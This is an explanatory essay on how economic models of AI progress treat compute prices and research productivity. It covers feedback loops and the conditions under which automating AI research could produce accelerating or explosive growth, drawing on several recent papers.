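# Fixed or Responsive? Compute Costs and Research Productivity in Economic Models of AI Progress

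## What does it mean to treat a parameter as fixed or as responding?

Economic models of AI progress are equations that relate spending on AI to what AI systems can do. Forecasters use them to estimate how quickly AI will improve, and economists use them to trace its effects on output and wages. The main physical input is computing power, or compute, meaning the calculations that specialised chips perform when a developer trains a model, runs experiments or serves customers. The other main input is research, which produces better algorithms, so that reaching a given capability takes less compute.

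A modeller has to put numbers on what compute costs and yields, and on how much progress a unit of research effort produces. The modeller can set a number from outside, so that nothing in the model can change it, or write down how it depends on the model's other variables. Economists call the first kind of number exogenous and the second endogenous. Endogenous numbers create feedback loops, which are chains of effects that lead from a variable back to itself. A positive loop reinforces a change, and a negative loop damps it.

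An exogenous parameter can change over time. If a forecast assumes that compute gets 30 percent cheaper every year, the price is exogenous because, in that forecast, it would fall just as fast if nobody bought a chip. The term describes how a model treats the price, and whether that treatment is reasonable depends on who is buying. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips can reasonably take the rental price as given, but an industry that triples its orders can't, because those orders help set the price.

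### Two parameters

Compute has a price, which is what a firm pays per unit of calculation, and a yield, which is the model performance it produces. The yield comes from a scaling law, an empirical relationship between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. The standard example is Chinchilla, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which relates training data and compute to a language model's error in predicting text. Each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by roughly the same amount, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 10 to 100.

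Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quantify this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark results. Their figure implies a gain of about 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute, or 15 per tenfold increase. The relation has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude of compute.

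Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, doubles when that compute halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Modellers usually feed effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by A, into the scaling law. This shortcut assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated annual gains of about 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones, which would make the shortcut's error grow over time.

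For research, the workhorse is the idea production function:

new ideas per year = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the yearly increase in A. R is research effort, which in AI combines human researchers, the compute that runs AI systems doing research work, and experimental compute. Experimental compute is what firms use for research runs, not for final training runs or serving customers. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, other things held fixed. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the ideas produced in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret a λ below 1 as a sign that researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among themselves.

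The exponent on A describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is easier to interpret through β (beta). At β = 0, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the existing stock, so constant effort sustains a constant growth rate. At β = 1, the existing stock has no effect, so constant effort adds the same number of ideas each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the stock. Above 1, the number added each year also falls. Ideas therefore get harder to find whenever β is above zero, in the sense that a constant percentage improvement takes ever more effort.

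Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, R^λ · A^(−β). Suppose now that the growth rate holds steady, as it does on a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at a constant rate. Then the push from rising effort has to cancel exactly the drag from rising difficulty:

λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A)

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

This ratio is the return to research. At r = 1, a doubling of effort goes with a doubling of the technology. The formula is popular because it needs only two growth rates, but it cannot separate λ from β, because two small exponents can give the same r as two large ones.

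Estimates of r differ widely by field. Trammell and Korinek report about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, so doubling research effort goes with a 26 percent improvement. They put software above 1 and semiconductors at about 5, if the semiconductor industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 for AI algorithms because they assume that efficiency and research effort each triple every year. This assumption is rough because they do not know how AI firms divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI assistance.

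"Research productivity" also has a simpler meaning. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, use it for the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and they find it falling sharply almost everywhere. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet semiconductors are also the industry with an r of about 5. These findings are compatible because, even with λ and β fixed for all time, growth per researcher falls whenever β is above zero and the workforce expands to keep growth steady. Growth per researcher is an outcome of the idea production function, so its decline is not evidence that the exponents have changed.

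### Quantities, prices and exponents

That confusion is one example of a general problem. A response can enter a model at three levels: quantities (how much firms buy), prices (what they pay for it), or exponents (what each unit yields). Someone who expects AI revenue to pay for more chips is talking about quantities. Someone who expects chipmakers to capture that revenue by charging more is talking about prices, and someone who expects larger training runs to stop yielding worthwhile gains is talking about an exponent, the slope of the scaling law. All three could be right, and they won't settle whether "compute is endogenous" until they notice that they mean different responses.

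Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation affects the world economy, makes investment and the cost of effective compute endogenous, but holds the returns to hardware and software research fixed at values the user sets before the simulation starts. An imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise the present value of consumption. The cost of effective compute falls as the planner pays for research, though rapid expansion carries extra costs. The model omits productivity growth unrelated to AI. It also omits market structure, so rivalry between AI firms cannot affect the results.

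Cunningham and colleagues divide what is fixed from what responds differently. In one version of their model, more capable AI raises a firm's revenue, which it spends on more chips and data. The quantities of these inputs respond, but the firm's purchases do not substantially change the prices it pays. That assumption is sensible for one firm, but less so when the same equations represent the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues do allow for the exponents to change as particular inputs run short.

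Exponents can also respond for reasons other than shortage. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ may be higher for machines than for people. Extra money spent on human research buys more separate brains, which communicate slowly, whereas extra money spent on automated research could buy one larger, well-integrated system. If they are right, a modeller who uses the human λ for automated research is holding fixed a parameter that should change, even if the model handles budgets and prices carefully.

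### A tripled budget

To see how much the choice can matter, suppose an AI firm and its rivals all triple their compute budgets. Let B be the firm's budget, P the price of a unit of compute and Q the number of units it buys, so that B = P × Q.

With an exogenous, constant price, Q rises in step with B, and the firm gets 3 times the compute.

The price could instead respond to demand. The supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 1, price rises in proportion to quantity, so P = kQ for some constant k. Then B = kQ², and Q grows with the square root of the budget. When the budget triples, the firm gets √3, or about 1.7, times the compute and pays about 1.7 times as much for each unit. This is a negative loop because more spending raises demand and therefore the price, so the extra spending buys less compute than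 it would at a fixed price.

Suppose instead that producers get better with practice, at a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that unit cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative output grows in proportion to output, and price stays proportional to unit cost, then P = kQ^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b ≈ 0.32. The budget equation becomes B = kQ^(1−0.32), which gives Q = (B/k)^(1/0.68). Tripling B multiplies Q by 3^1.47, or about 5.

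The positive feedback loop behind that figure works in rounds. At the old price, the tripled budget buys 3 times as much compute. Production at that scale cuts unit cost by 30 percent, so the same budget buys 4.3 times the original amount. This expansion cuts unit cost again, raising the total to 4.8 times, then to just under 5, until it settles at 5.05. Each round's percentage increase is about a third of the previous round's, so the loop amplifies the initial increase but does not make compute grow without limit.

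| Assumption about price | Compute bought | Price per unit | Gain on the capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 times | unchanged | 7.1 points |
| Rises with demand (supply elasticity of 1) | 1.7 times | up 73 percent | 3.6 points |
| Falls with experience (learning rate of 20 percent) | 5.1 times | down 41 percent | 10.5 points |

The last column applies the scaling-law slope of Cunningham and colleagues to each quantity, assuming that all the extra compute goes into training and that algorithms don't change. The same spending buys a gain almost three times as large under the most favourable assumption as under the least favourable.

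If the two responses operate together, the price is kQ^(1−0.32), and the firm gets about 1.9 times the compute. That figure doesn't account for their difference in timing. A shortage can raise prices within weeks, while experience accumulates over years, and a sudden jump in orders raises cumulative output much less than it raises current output.

In all of these calculations, quantities are endogenous, and so are prices except in the constant-price case, but the exponents are fixed. The exponents could also respond. If years of high prices led chipmakers to build new factories, for example, the supply elasticity itself would rise. At an elasticity of 3 and with no learning, the tripled budget would buy 2.3 times the compute instead of 1.7 times.

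Mixing up the levels also biases estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues point out that growth in research spending is the sum of growth in input prices and growth in research effort. If the supply elasticity is 1, half of the log growth in spending comes from higher input prices. An analyst who used spending to measure effort would then find twice the true growth in R and estimate r at half its true value. In the learning case, the analyst would instead overstate r by nearly half.

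### How technology moved inside the growth model

Economists argued about this for technology in general long before they did for AI. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, output depends on capital, labour and a technology term that improves over time at a rate firms and governments cannot change. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes it as technology that arrives from outside, free for every firm to use. According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, Solow nevertheless recognised that technical change might itself be endogenous, and in 1957 he used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the relation between inputs and output.

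In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, Kenneth Arrow objected that this arrangement left time as the explanatory variable. He called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance", though necessary in practice, and proposed experience as the explanation instead. One of his examples was the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour rose by close to 2 percent a year for fifteen years without new investment. In his model, knowledge grows as a by-product of investment, so a boom in investment raises productivity even if nobody does research on purpose. Romer later complained that Arrow had only moved the exogenous assumption, because knowledge now responded to investment but the strict proportion between them was unexplained. In the terms used above, Arrow had made a quantity endogenous and kept an exponent fixed. The same complaint applies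 to the 20 percent learning rate in the compute example.

Romer wanted to model research that firms undertake for profit, so he had to explain how they could recover its cost. A design is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to reuse. In his illustration, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. To double production, it needs a second factory and more workers, but not a new design. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of making one more drive, sales would cover the factories and workers but not the engineering time. Innovators therefore need some power to charge more than this cost, and the prospect of doing so draws them into research. In Romer's model, a larger market induces more research and faster growth, so the pace of technological progress responds to demand.

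In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, each innovation destroys the profits of the one before it, so a firm deciding how much to invest must consider how soon a rival will overtake it. Faster progress can therefore weaken the incentive to innovate, a negative feedback loop that Romer's model lacks.

Both approaches implied that a larger research effort would permanently raise the growth rate, which amounts to setting β at zero. But research workforces in rich countries expanded enormously while growth stayed roughly constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept Romer's profit-seeking researchers but in effect let β exceed zero to fit this record. Long-run technology growth then equals r times the growth of the research workforce, which cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because research produces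 all of it, but its long-run rate depends on parameters, including population growth, that Jones notes economists usually take as exogenous.

Most economic models of AI progress descend from this one, but they include the part that Jones left outside. Once AI systems can do research, firms can manufacture researchers. Trammell and Korinek consider the case where r is 1/3 and machines take over research but not production. The steady rate of technological growth then rises from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it, although λ and β have not changed. The whole increase comes from research effort, a quantity that now grows with the economy's output. With a high enough r, the same change could make growth keep accelerating.

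### Lucas's critique and the extrapolation of trends

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) gives the classic objection to forecasting without this theory, for example by simply extending a fifteen-year trend of steady growth in training compute. Lucas was criticising the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. The equations in such a model, he argued, summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect and change when the conditions they face change. A new policy will therefore alter the equations themselves, so a simulation that holds the old ones fixed is not a reliable guide to the new policy's effects.

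His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose that sellers produce more only when prices rise by more than they expected. During a period of steady average inflation, the data will show that output is reliably higher when inflation is higher. If a government then chooses permanently higher inflation to raise output, it will get the inflation without the extra output, because sellers will come to expect it. The estimated relation was accurate for the years it covered, but it stopped holding because the government based its policy on it.

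Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. That trend reflects decisions firms made given the chip prices and revenue hopes they had at the time, and the money came largely from investors betting on future earnings rather than from current sales. If the hopes or the prices change, so will the trend. The trend in algorithmic efficiency also depends on such decisions, though less obviously. Suppose that efficiency has tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so that r is 1. Extrapolating that trend assumes that effort will keep tripling. If the growth of effort fell by half (in logarithms), efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, even with no change in how hard ideas are to find.

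Lucas considered the problem only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, because behaviour usually adapts slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors. He expected large and unpredictable errors over longer horizons, and above all in comparisons of policies. His critique therefore matters little for a projection of next year's training runs, but much more for an estimate of what a tax on chips or a cap on training compute would do by 2035, if that estimate relies on trends from years without either policy.

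The critique also applies to some parameters more than others. Lucas allowed that relations can drift for reasons unrelated to anyone's expectations, and he gave technological change as an example. The slope of a scaling law depends mostly on how neural networks learn, not on investors' expectations. A supply elasticity, however, summarises chipmakers' choices, which depend on whether they think a surge in orders will last. An elasticity measured while they expected the boom to pass would understate how much capacity they will build once they believe it will last. Using such an elasticity in an equation makes the price of compute endogenous, but the elasticity is still an estimate from past behaviour and can fail in the same way as the trend it replaced. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behavioural parameters shift when the rules change, which he admitted was scientifically more demanding.

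## When does a feedback loop speed up progress, and when does it die out?

In the tripled-budget example, the loop from experience to cheaper chips leveled off because each round added less than the one before. AI systems that help to improve AI also form a positive loop, and whether it levels off or speeds up depends on how much each round adds.

### One technology that improves itself

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that its yearly increase depends only on its current level:

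dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Each doubling of S then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is −1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from S = 1, the doublings take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so infinitely many fit into one year. Economists call such growth explosive, and the date at which S becomes infinite is a singularity. If β is 0, every doubling takes about 0.69 years, which is exponential growth. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, so the growth rate keeps falling. The technology improves itself in all three cases, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee explosive growth.

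Suppose AI software does all the research on its own successors, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research, so effort is proportional to S, and the idea production function becomes dS/dt = S^(1−β+λ), leaving out a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the research labour, and at r = 1 that is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

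Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses human population growth as an example of r above 1. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because a larger population had more people finding better ways to farm. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 eventually in any such system, for example near physical limits, so growth accelerates during only part of an S-shaped curve.

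### Loops through several sectors

Software that would slow down on its own can still accelerate if it improves something else that improves software. Let H be the quality of computer chips:

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) · H^(φ_S)

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) · S^(φ_H)

Here φ_S (phi) measures how much better hardware helps software research, and φ_H measures how much better software helps hardware research. These are spillovers, benefits of one sector's research that reach another. Both βs are positive, so either technology would slow down without the other. Together they accelerate if

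β_S · β_H < φ_S · φ_H

A 1 percent improvement in software speeds up hardware research until hardware is φ_H/β_H percent better than it would otherwise have been. At that point, rising difficulty has cancelled the boost. Each 1 percent improvement in hardware then improves software by φ_S/β_S percent. If both βs are 0.5 and both φs are 0.4, the initial 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of 0.64 percent, and the loop dies out. If both φs are 0.6, the further improvement is 1.44 percent, and the gains grow with each round. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but there is no loop if either spillover is zero.

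Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for such calculations. They draw a model as a set of arrows between variables and attach an elasticity to each arrow. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and the strength of the system is the sum of its loops' strengths. Growth accelerates without outside help if that sum is above 1.

Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect the discovery of further algorithms, with an elasticity of 1−β. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Suppose 1−β is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capabilities raises yearly discoveries by 0.2 percent. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.8. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises yearly discoveries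 by only 0.8 percent, so the growth rate falls. If capabilities helped research twice as much, the total would be 1.2, and progress would keep speeding up with no more chips or human researchers than before, which is called self-sustaining acceleration.

Simple addition works here because only algorithmic efficiency builds up over time. When compute and data also build up, the test uses the dominant eigenvalue of a table showing how strongly each stock raises the yearly additions to itself and the others. To find it, the modeller looks for a mix of percentage increases in the stocks that produces the same mix of increases in their yearly additions, scaled by a common factor. That factor is the eigenvalue. In the software and hardware example, raising both stocks by 1 percent raises the yearly additions to each by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 percent, so the eigenvalue is 1.1. The additions grow faster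 in percentage terms than the stocks, so growth rates rise. If both φs are 0.4, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth rates fall.

Cunningham and colleagues use this test for the version of their model with economic loops, where the output of the economy or of one firm pays for compute and data. The condition is that three parts must add up to more than 1.

| Part | Chain of effects | Strength | Example |
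|---|---|---|---|
| Core loop | Algorithms → capabilities → new algorithms | (0.8 × 0.4) / 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Training compute and data | Capabilities → output → training compute and data → capabilities | 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.2) | 0.25 |
| Experimental and inference compute | Capabilities → output → compute for research → new algorithms → capabilities | 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.16 |

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration and assume that 1 percent more capability raises output by 0.25 percent and that β is 0.5. The modeller divides by β wherever a chain passes through new algorithms, to convert a faster rate of discovery into the lasting improvement it supports. The total is 1.05, so the loops together sustain acceleration, although none comes close to doing so alone.

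The training loop doesn't involve algorithmic progress, so an AI industry could in principle accelerate just by earning money and spending it on larger training runs. The condition for this acceleration holds only under the assumption that every kind of compute and the stock of data grow one for one with output. It also depends on the elasticity of output to capabilities, for which Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence. In a survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop, which they estimate is still too weak to sustain acceleration alone.

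### Automation across the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply the loop arithmetic to a whole economy. Their model has one sector that produces ordinary output (Y) and three that do research: on software (S), on hardware (H) and on technology in general (A, which here no longer stands for algorithmic efficiency). In each sector AI performs a share f of the work that people used to do. A technological loop arises because better software and chips provide more research labour to every sector. An economic loop arises because higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if

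f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

where α is the share of capital in output.

The terms come from tracing the effects of 1 percent annual growth in effective compute. Effort in software research grows by f_S percent, which sustains software growth of f_S·r_S percent. Hardware works the same way. General technology grows by f_A·r_A percent and raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. These repeated rounds multiply the effect by 1/(1−α). Automation in ordinary production also raises output, contributing f_Y percent after the same rounds. Effective compute is the product of the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates add up. If their sum is more than 1 percent, the initial growth has produced faster growth.

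Davidson and colleagues set r at 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. If α is 40 percent, the last term has a weight of 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53.

| Sector | Weight | 13 percent automation everywhere | Software research fully automated, 5 percent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
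| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | | about 1 | 1.33 |

When automation is equal in all sectors, the threshold is about 13 percent. Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total because its return to research is so high. In simulations by Davidson and colleagues, 15 percent automation in every sector leads to a singularity after 16 years, and 20 percent leads to one after 9 years.

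The other case is closer to what AI firms are attempting. With r_S at 1, fully automating software research alone brings the total to exactly 1, which would give steady exponential growth. The 5 percent automation in the other sectors raises the total to about 1.33, and the simulated singularity arrives in about six years. With 20 percent automation everywhere, the total is higher, at about 1.5, but the singularity arrives later. The total determines whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on how fast each technology improves, and software probably improves fastest.

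The value of 5 for hardware is uncertain. Forethought starts from the same estimate, lowers it to 3 to count only the contribution of researchers' thinking, doubles it because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lowers that to about 4 because the easiest improvements are disappearing. With a value of 3, the uniform threshold rises from 13 to 18 percent. The software case is less sensitive to hardware, since its total falls only to 1.23, but it depends heavily on software's own return. If r_S were below about 0.67, the total would be below 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r_S, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the total could be above or below 1.

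Forethought also adds up the returns of the loops involved and estimates a chance of roughly 50 percent that the software loop accelerates on its own, 75 percent if AI also designs chips, and 90 percent if AI and robots also build them. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

Trammell and Korinek conclude from the wider growth literature that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. This is compatible with the condition above, where fully automating ordinary output is enough to reach 1, so any automated research on top makes growth explosive. Fully automating general research contributes only 0.53.

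### How long one cycle takes

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a forecast of a singularity in six years can't be taken literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a date as a sign that the model must stop being accurate before then. Ord also argues that the singularity comes from the unrealistic assumption that improvements feed back instantly.

In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better AI system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If S starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dS/dt = S², it becomes infinite after one year. If each generation instead adds S² to S in a single step, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but S is finite after any finite number of steps. Infinitely many steps fit into a limited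 period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, for example by halving with each step.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far, because chip factories and training runs both need some minimum time. On one plausible path, growth accelerates while automation shortens generation times, becomes a much faster exponential once they reach their minimum, and finally levels off. With a minimum generation time, the model of Davidson and colleagues no longer produces a singularity, but it still produces a period of acceleration.

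Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the test for acceleration. The model has a recursive reproduction number, which resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) / (rate at which research gets harder)

If the number is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the improvement fades. For fully automated software research with constant exponents and no losses, the number equals r. The term for losses is useful because an AI system can produce good ideas that never get through testing and review. With a gain of 0.9, a hardening rate of 0.6 and 80 percent of the gain getting through, the number is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.2. If slow human review cut the share to 60 percent,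 the number would fall to 0.9, and the loop would die out even though the AI was just as good at research.

The delay doesn't affect whether the number is above 1, but it limits how fast an improvement can compound. At 1.2 and six months per cycle, a small improvement grows by at most 44 percent a year, however much the firm spends. More spending does speed up overall progress, so rapid progress is not evidence that the loop sustains itself. Slow progress doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop either, because a loop just above 1 may amplify improvements too slowly for anyone to notice.

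Two further results in Burtsev matter for forecasts. As research approaches the limits of a paradigm, hardening rises without bound, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 unless a breakthrough moves the limits. Several firms can also pass the threshold together when none of them would alone. For example, if two firms each keep 0.7 of their own improvement per cycle and gain 0.4 from the other's, progress would die out at either firm alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1.

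### What the model of Davidson and colleagues still fixes

Output, compute and research are endogenous in this model, but the economy saves a constant share of its output and devotes a constant share of its resources to each kind of research. The level of automation is set outside the model.

Davidson and colleagues defend the constant savings rate by citing Trammell and Korinek's review. The condition also supports this assumption, because the savings rate doesn't appear in it. An economy that always saves 40 percent of its output has more chips than one that always saves 20 percent, and would reach a singularity sooner, but both have the same threshold. The same is true of constant research shares.

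Suppose the savings rate fell as people got richer, so that they saved only enough to replace worn-out chips with the same number of newer ones. Output would then no longer add to the stock of compute, and only the software and hardware terms would remain in the condition. With full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, those terms add up to 1.25, which is above the cutoff of 1, so growth still accelerates. With 15 percent automation everywhere, they add up to only 0.9, and the explosion predicted in the model for 16 years from now doesn't happen. The uniform level of automation needed for an explosion rises from 13 to about 17 percent.

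The assumption of constant savings therefore matters fairly little when software leads, but a good deal when automation is spread thinly across the economy. Investors who expected an explosion might save more than the assumed rate because returns would be high, or less because they would soon be rich anyway. Models in which investors choose how much to invest could address this question.

Fixing the level of automation understates the strength of the loops in one way and overstates it in another. It leaves out the likelihood that better AI will take over more tasks, which would strengthen the loops. But it also implies, contrary to the view of many economists, that 1 percent more effective compute always adds f percent to research effort, no matter how abundant compute becomes relative to people.

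### Bottlenecks

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

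Whether a feedback loop speeds up progress or dies out depends mainly on how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. Suppose software makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs and the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 0.5, meaning that a 1 percent change in their relative price changes the ratio in which firms use them by 0.5 percent. Unlimited free software would then raise output by only about 2 percent, because everything else would still be as scarce as before. At an elasticity of 1, which corresponds to the constant f in the condition above, adding more software would raise output without limit.

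In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, historically in the American economy, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. On this account, automation is valuable mainly because it moves tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their differing views on weak links.

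Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that is for AI research, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. The tasks in this model are complements, so the tasks that AI can't do, which people must still do, can slow research as a whole. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, automating half of all research tasks can multiply total research effort by at most 6, even with unlimited compute. Automating 90 percent raises that limit to about 370.

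Progress therefore requires the human share of tasks to fall steadily, so that the ceiling keeps rising. It also requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Otherwise, as AI took over more tasks, the same chips would be spread over more work, and the number of artificial researchers would not grow.

Each requirement has its own return to research, and the loop accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the expansion of AI into new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The first estimate is based on the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. In simulations that draw each input at random from a plausible range, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the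 published evidence.

These results partly reverse the weak-links argument. Tasks that only people can do are the tighter constraint in about 20 percent of the simulated cases, and efficiency is the tighter one in the rest. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it addresses only the part of the bottleneck objection about human labour.

One part of the technology can also become a bottleneck for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half of the compute cost, eliminating the compute cost of that one cuts the total only in half. Other algorithms have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In either case, a feedback loop can be above the threshold for a while and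 then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, so an early burst of progress in such areas would be weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

### Limits to parallel research

Even if AI could do every research task, a million AI researchers might not get much more done in a week than a thousand. Standard models account for duplicated work with a λ below 1, but they set no limit on the speed of progress. At a λ of 0.5, a million times the effort makes progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several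 times over.

AI research has similar constraints. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds a variable for parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb.

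This can weaken the link from better software to more research. Suppose r is 1.2. If the amount of effort that can be absorbed rises by at least 1 percent with every 1 percent improvement in software, the loop's strength stays at 1.2. If it rises by 0.9 percent, the strength falls to 1.08, and growth still accelerates, but more slowly. At about 0.83 percent, the strength is 1, and automation raises the growth rate, which then stays constant.

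This objection has good replies, several of them from Trammell. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large jump in how many can work together. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as existing parallelization technology. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers, and AI systems won't leave to found rival firms, as human researchers do. Developers might eventually make a team of AIs more varied in its thinking than a human team, although copies of one model tend to share blind spots today.

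There is still a ceiling after a large jump, however, and we can't tell from past data how quickly it would then rise. Trammell believes that research effort has usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating it. If so, historical estimates of r come from a period when the ceiling hardly mattered. An r above 1 is then not enough to establish that a software explosion would happen on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

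## Does rising demand for AI make computing power dearer?

In the economic loops described above, AI firms spend their revenue on compute. But when every firm's revenue rises at once, part of the extra money goes to higher prices, as in the tripled-budget example, because the firms are bidding against each other for chips whose makers planned production long before.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when better models make AI more valuable to customers. In early 2026, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own became so popular that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells data on the chip market and arranges some rental deals, so it is well informed but has a financial interest in the market. Serving the new customers takes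 more chips, but the number of chips in working data centers can't change much within a few months. Rents therefore rise until some would-be users give up. Everyone still buying gets less compute per dollar, and models improve more slowly than they would have at the old price.

The size of the price rise depends on two elasticities. Let s be the supply elasticity, and let d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity that buyers want when the price rises by one percent. If better models make buyers want x percent more compute at the old price, then approximately

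price rise = x / (s + d) percent

quantity rise = s·x / (s + d) percent

Suppose x is 20 and d is 0.5. In the first months s is close to zero, so the price rises by about 40 percent and the quantity hardly changes. If s reaches 2 once manufacturers and data center builders have had time to expand, the price will be 8 percent above its starting point and the quantity 16 percent above.

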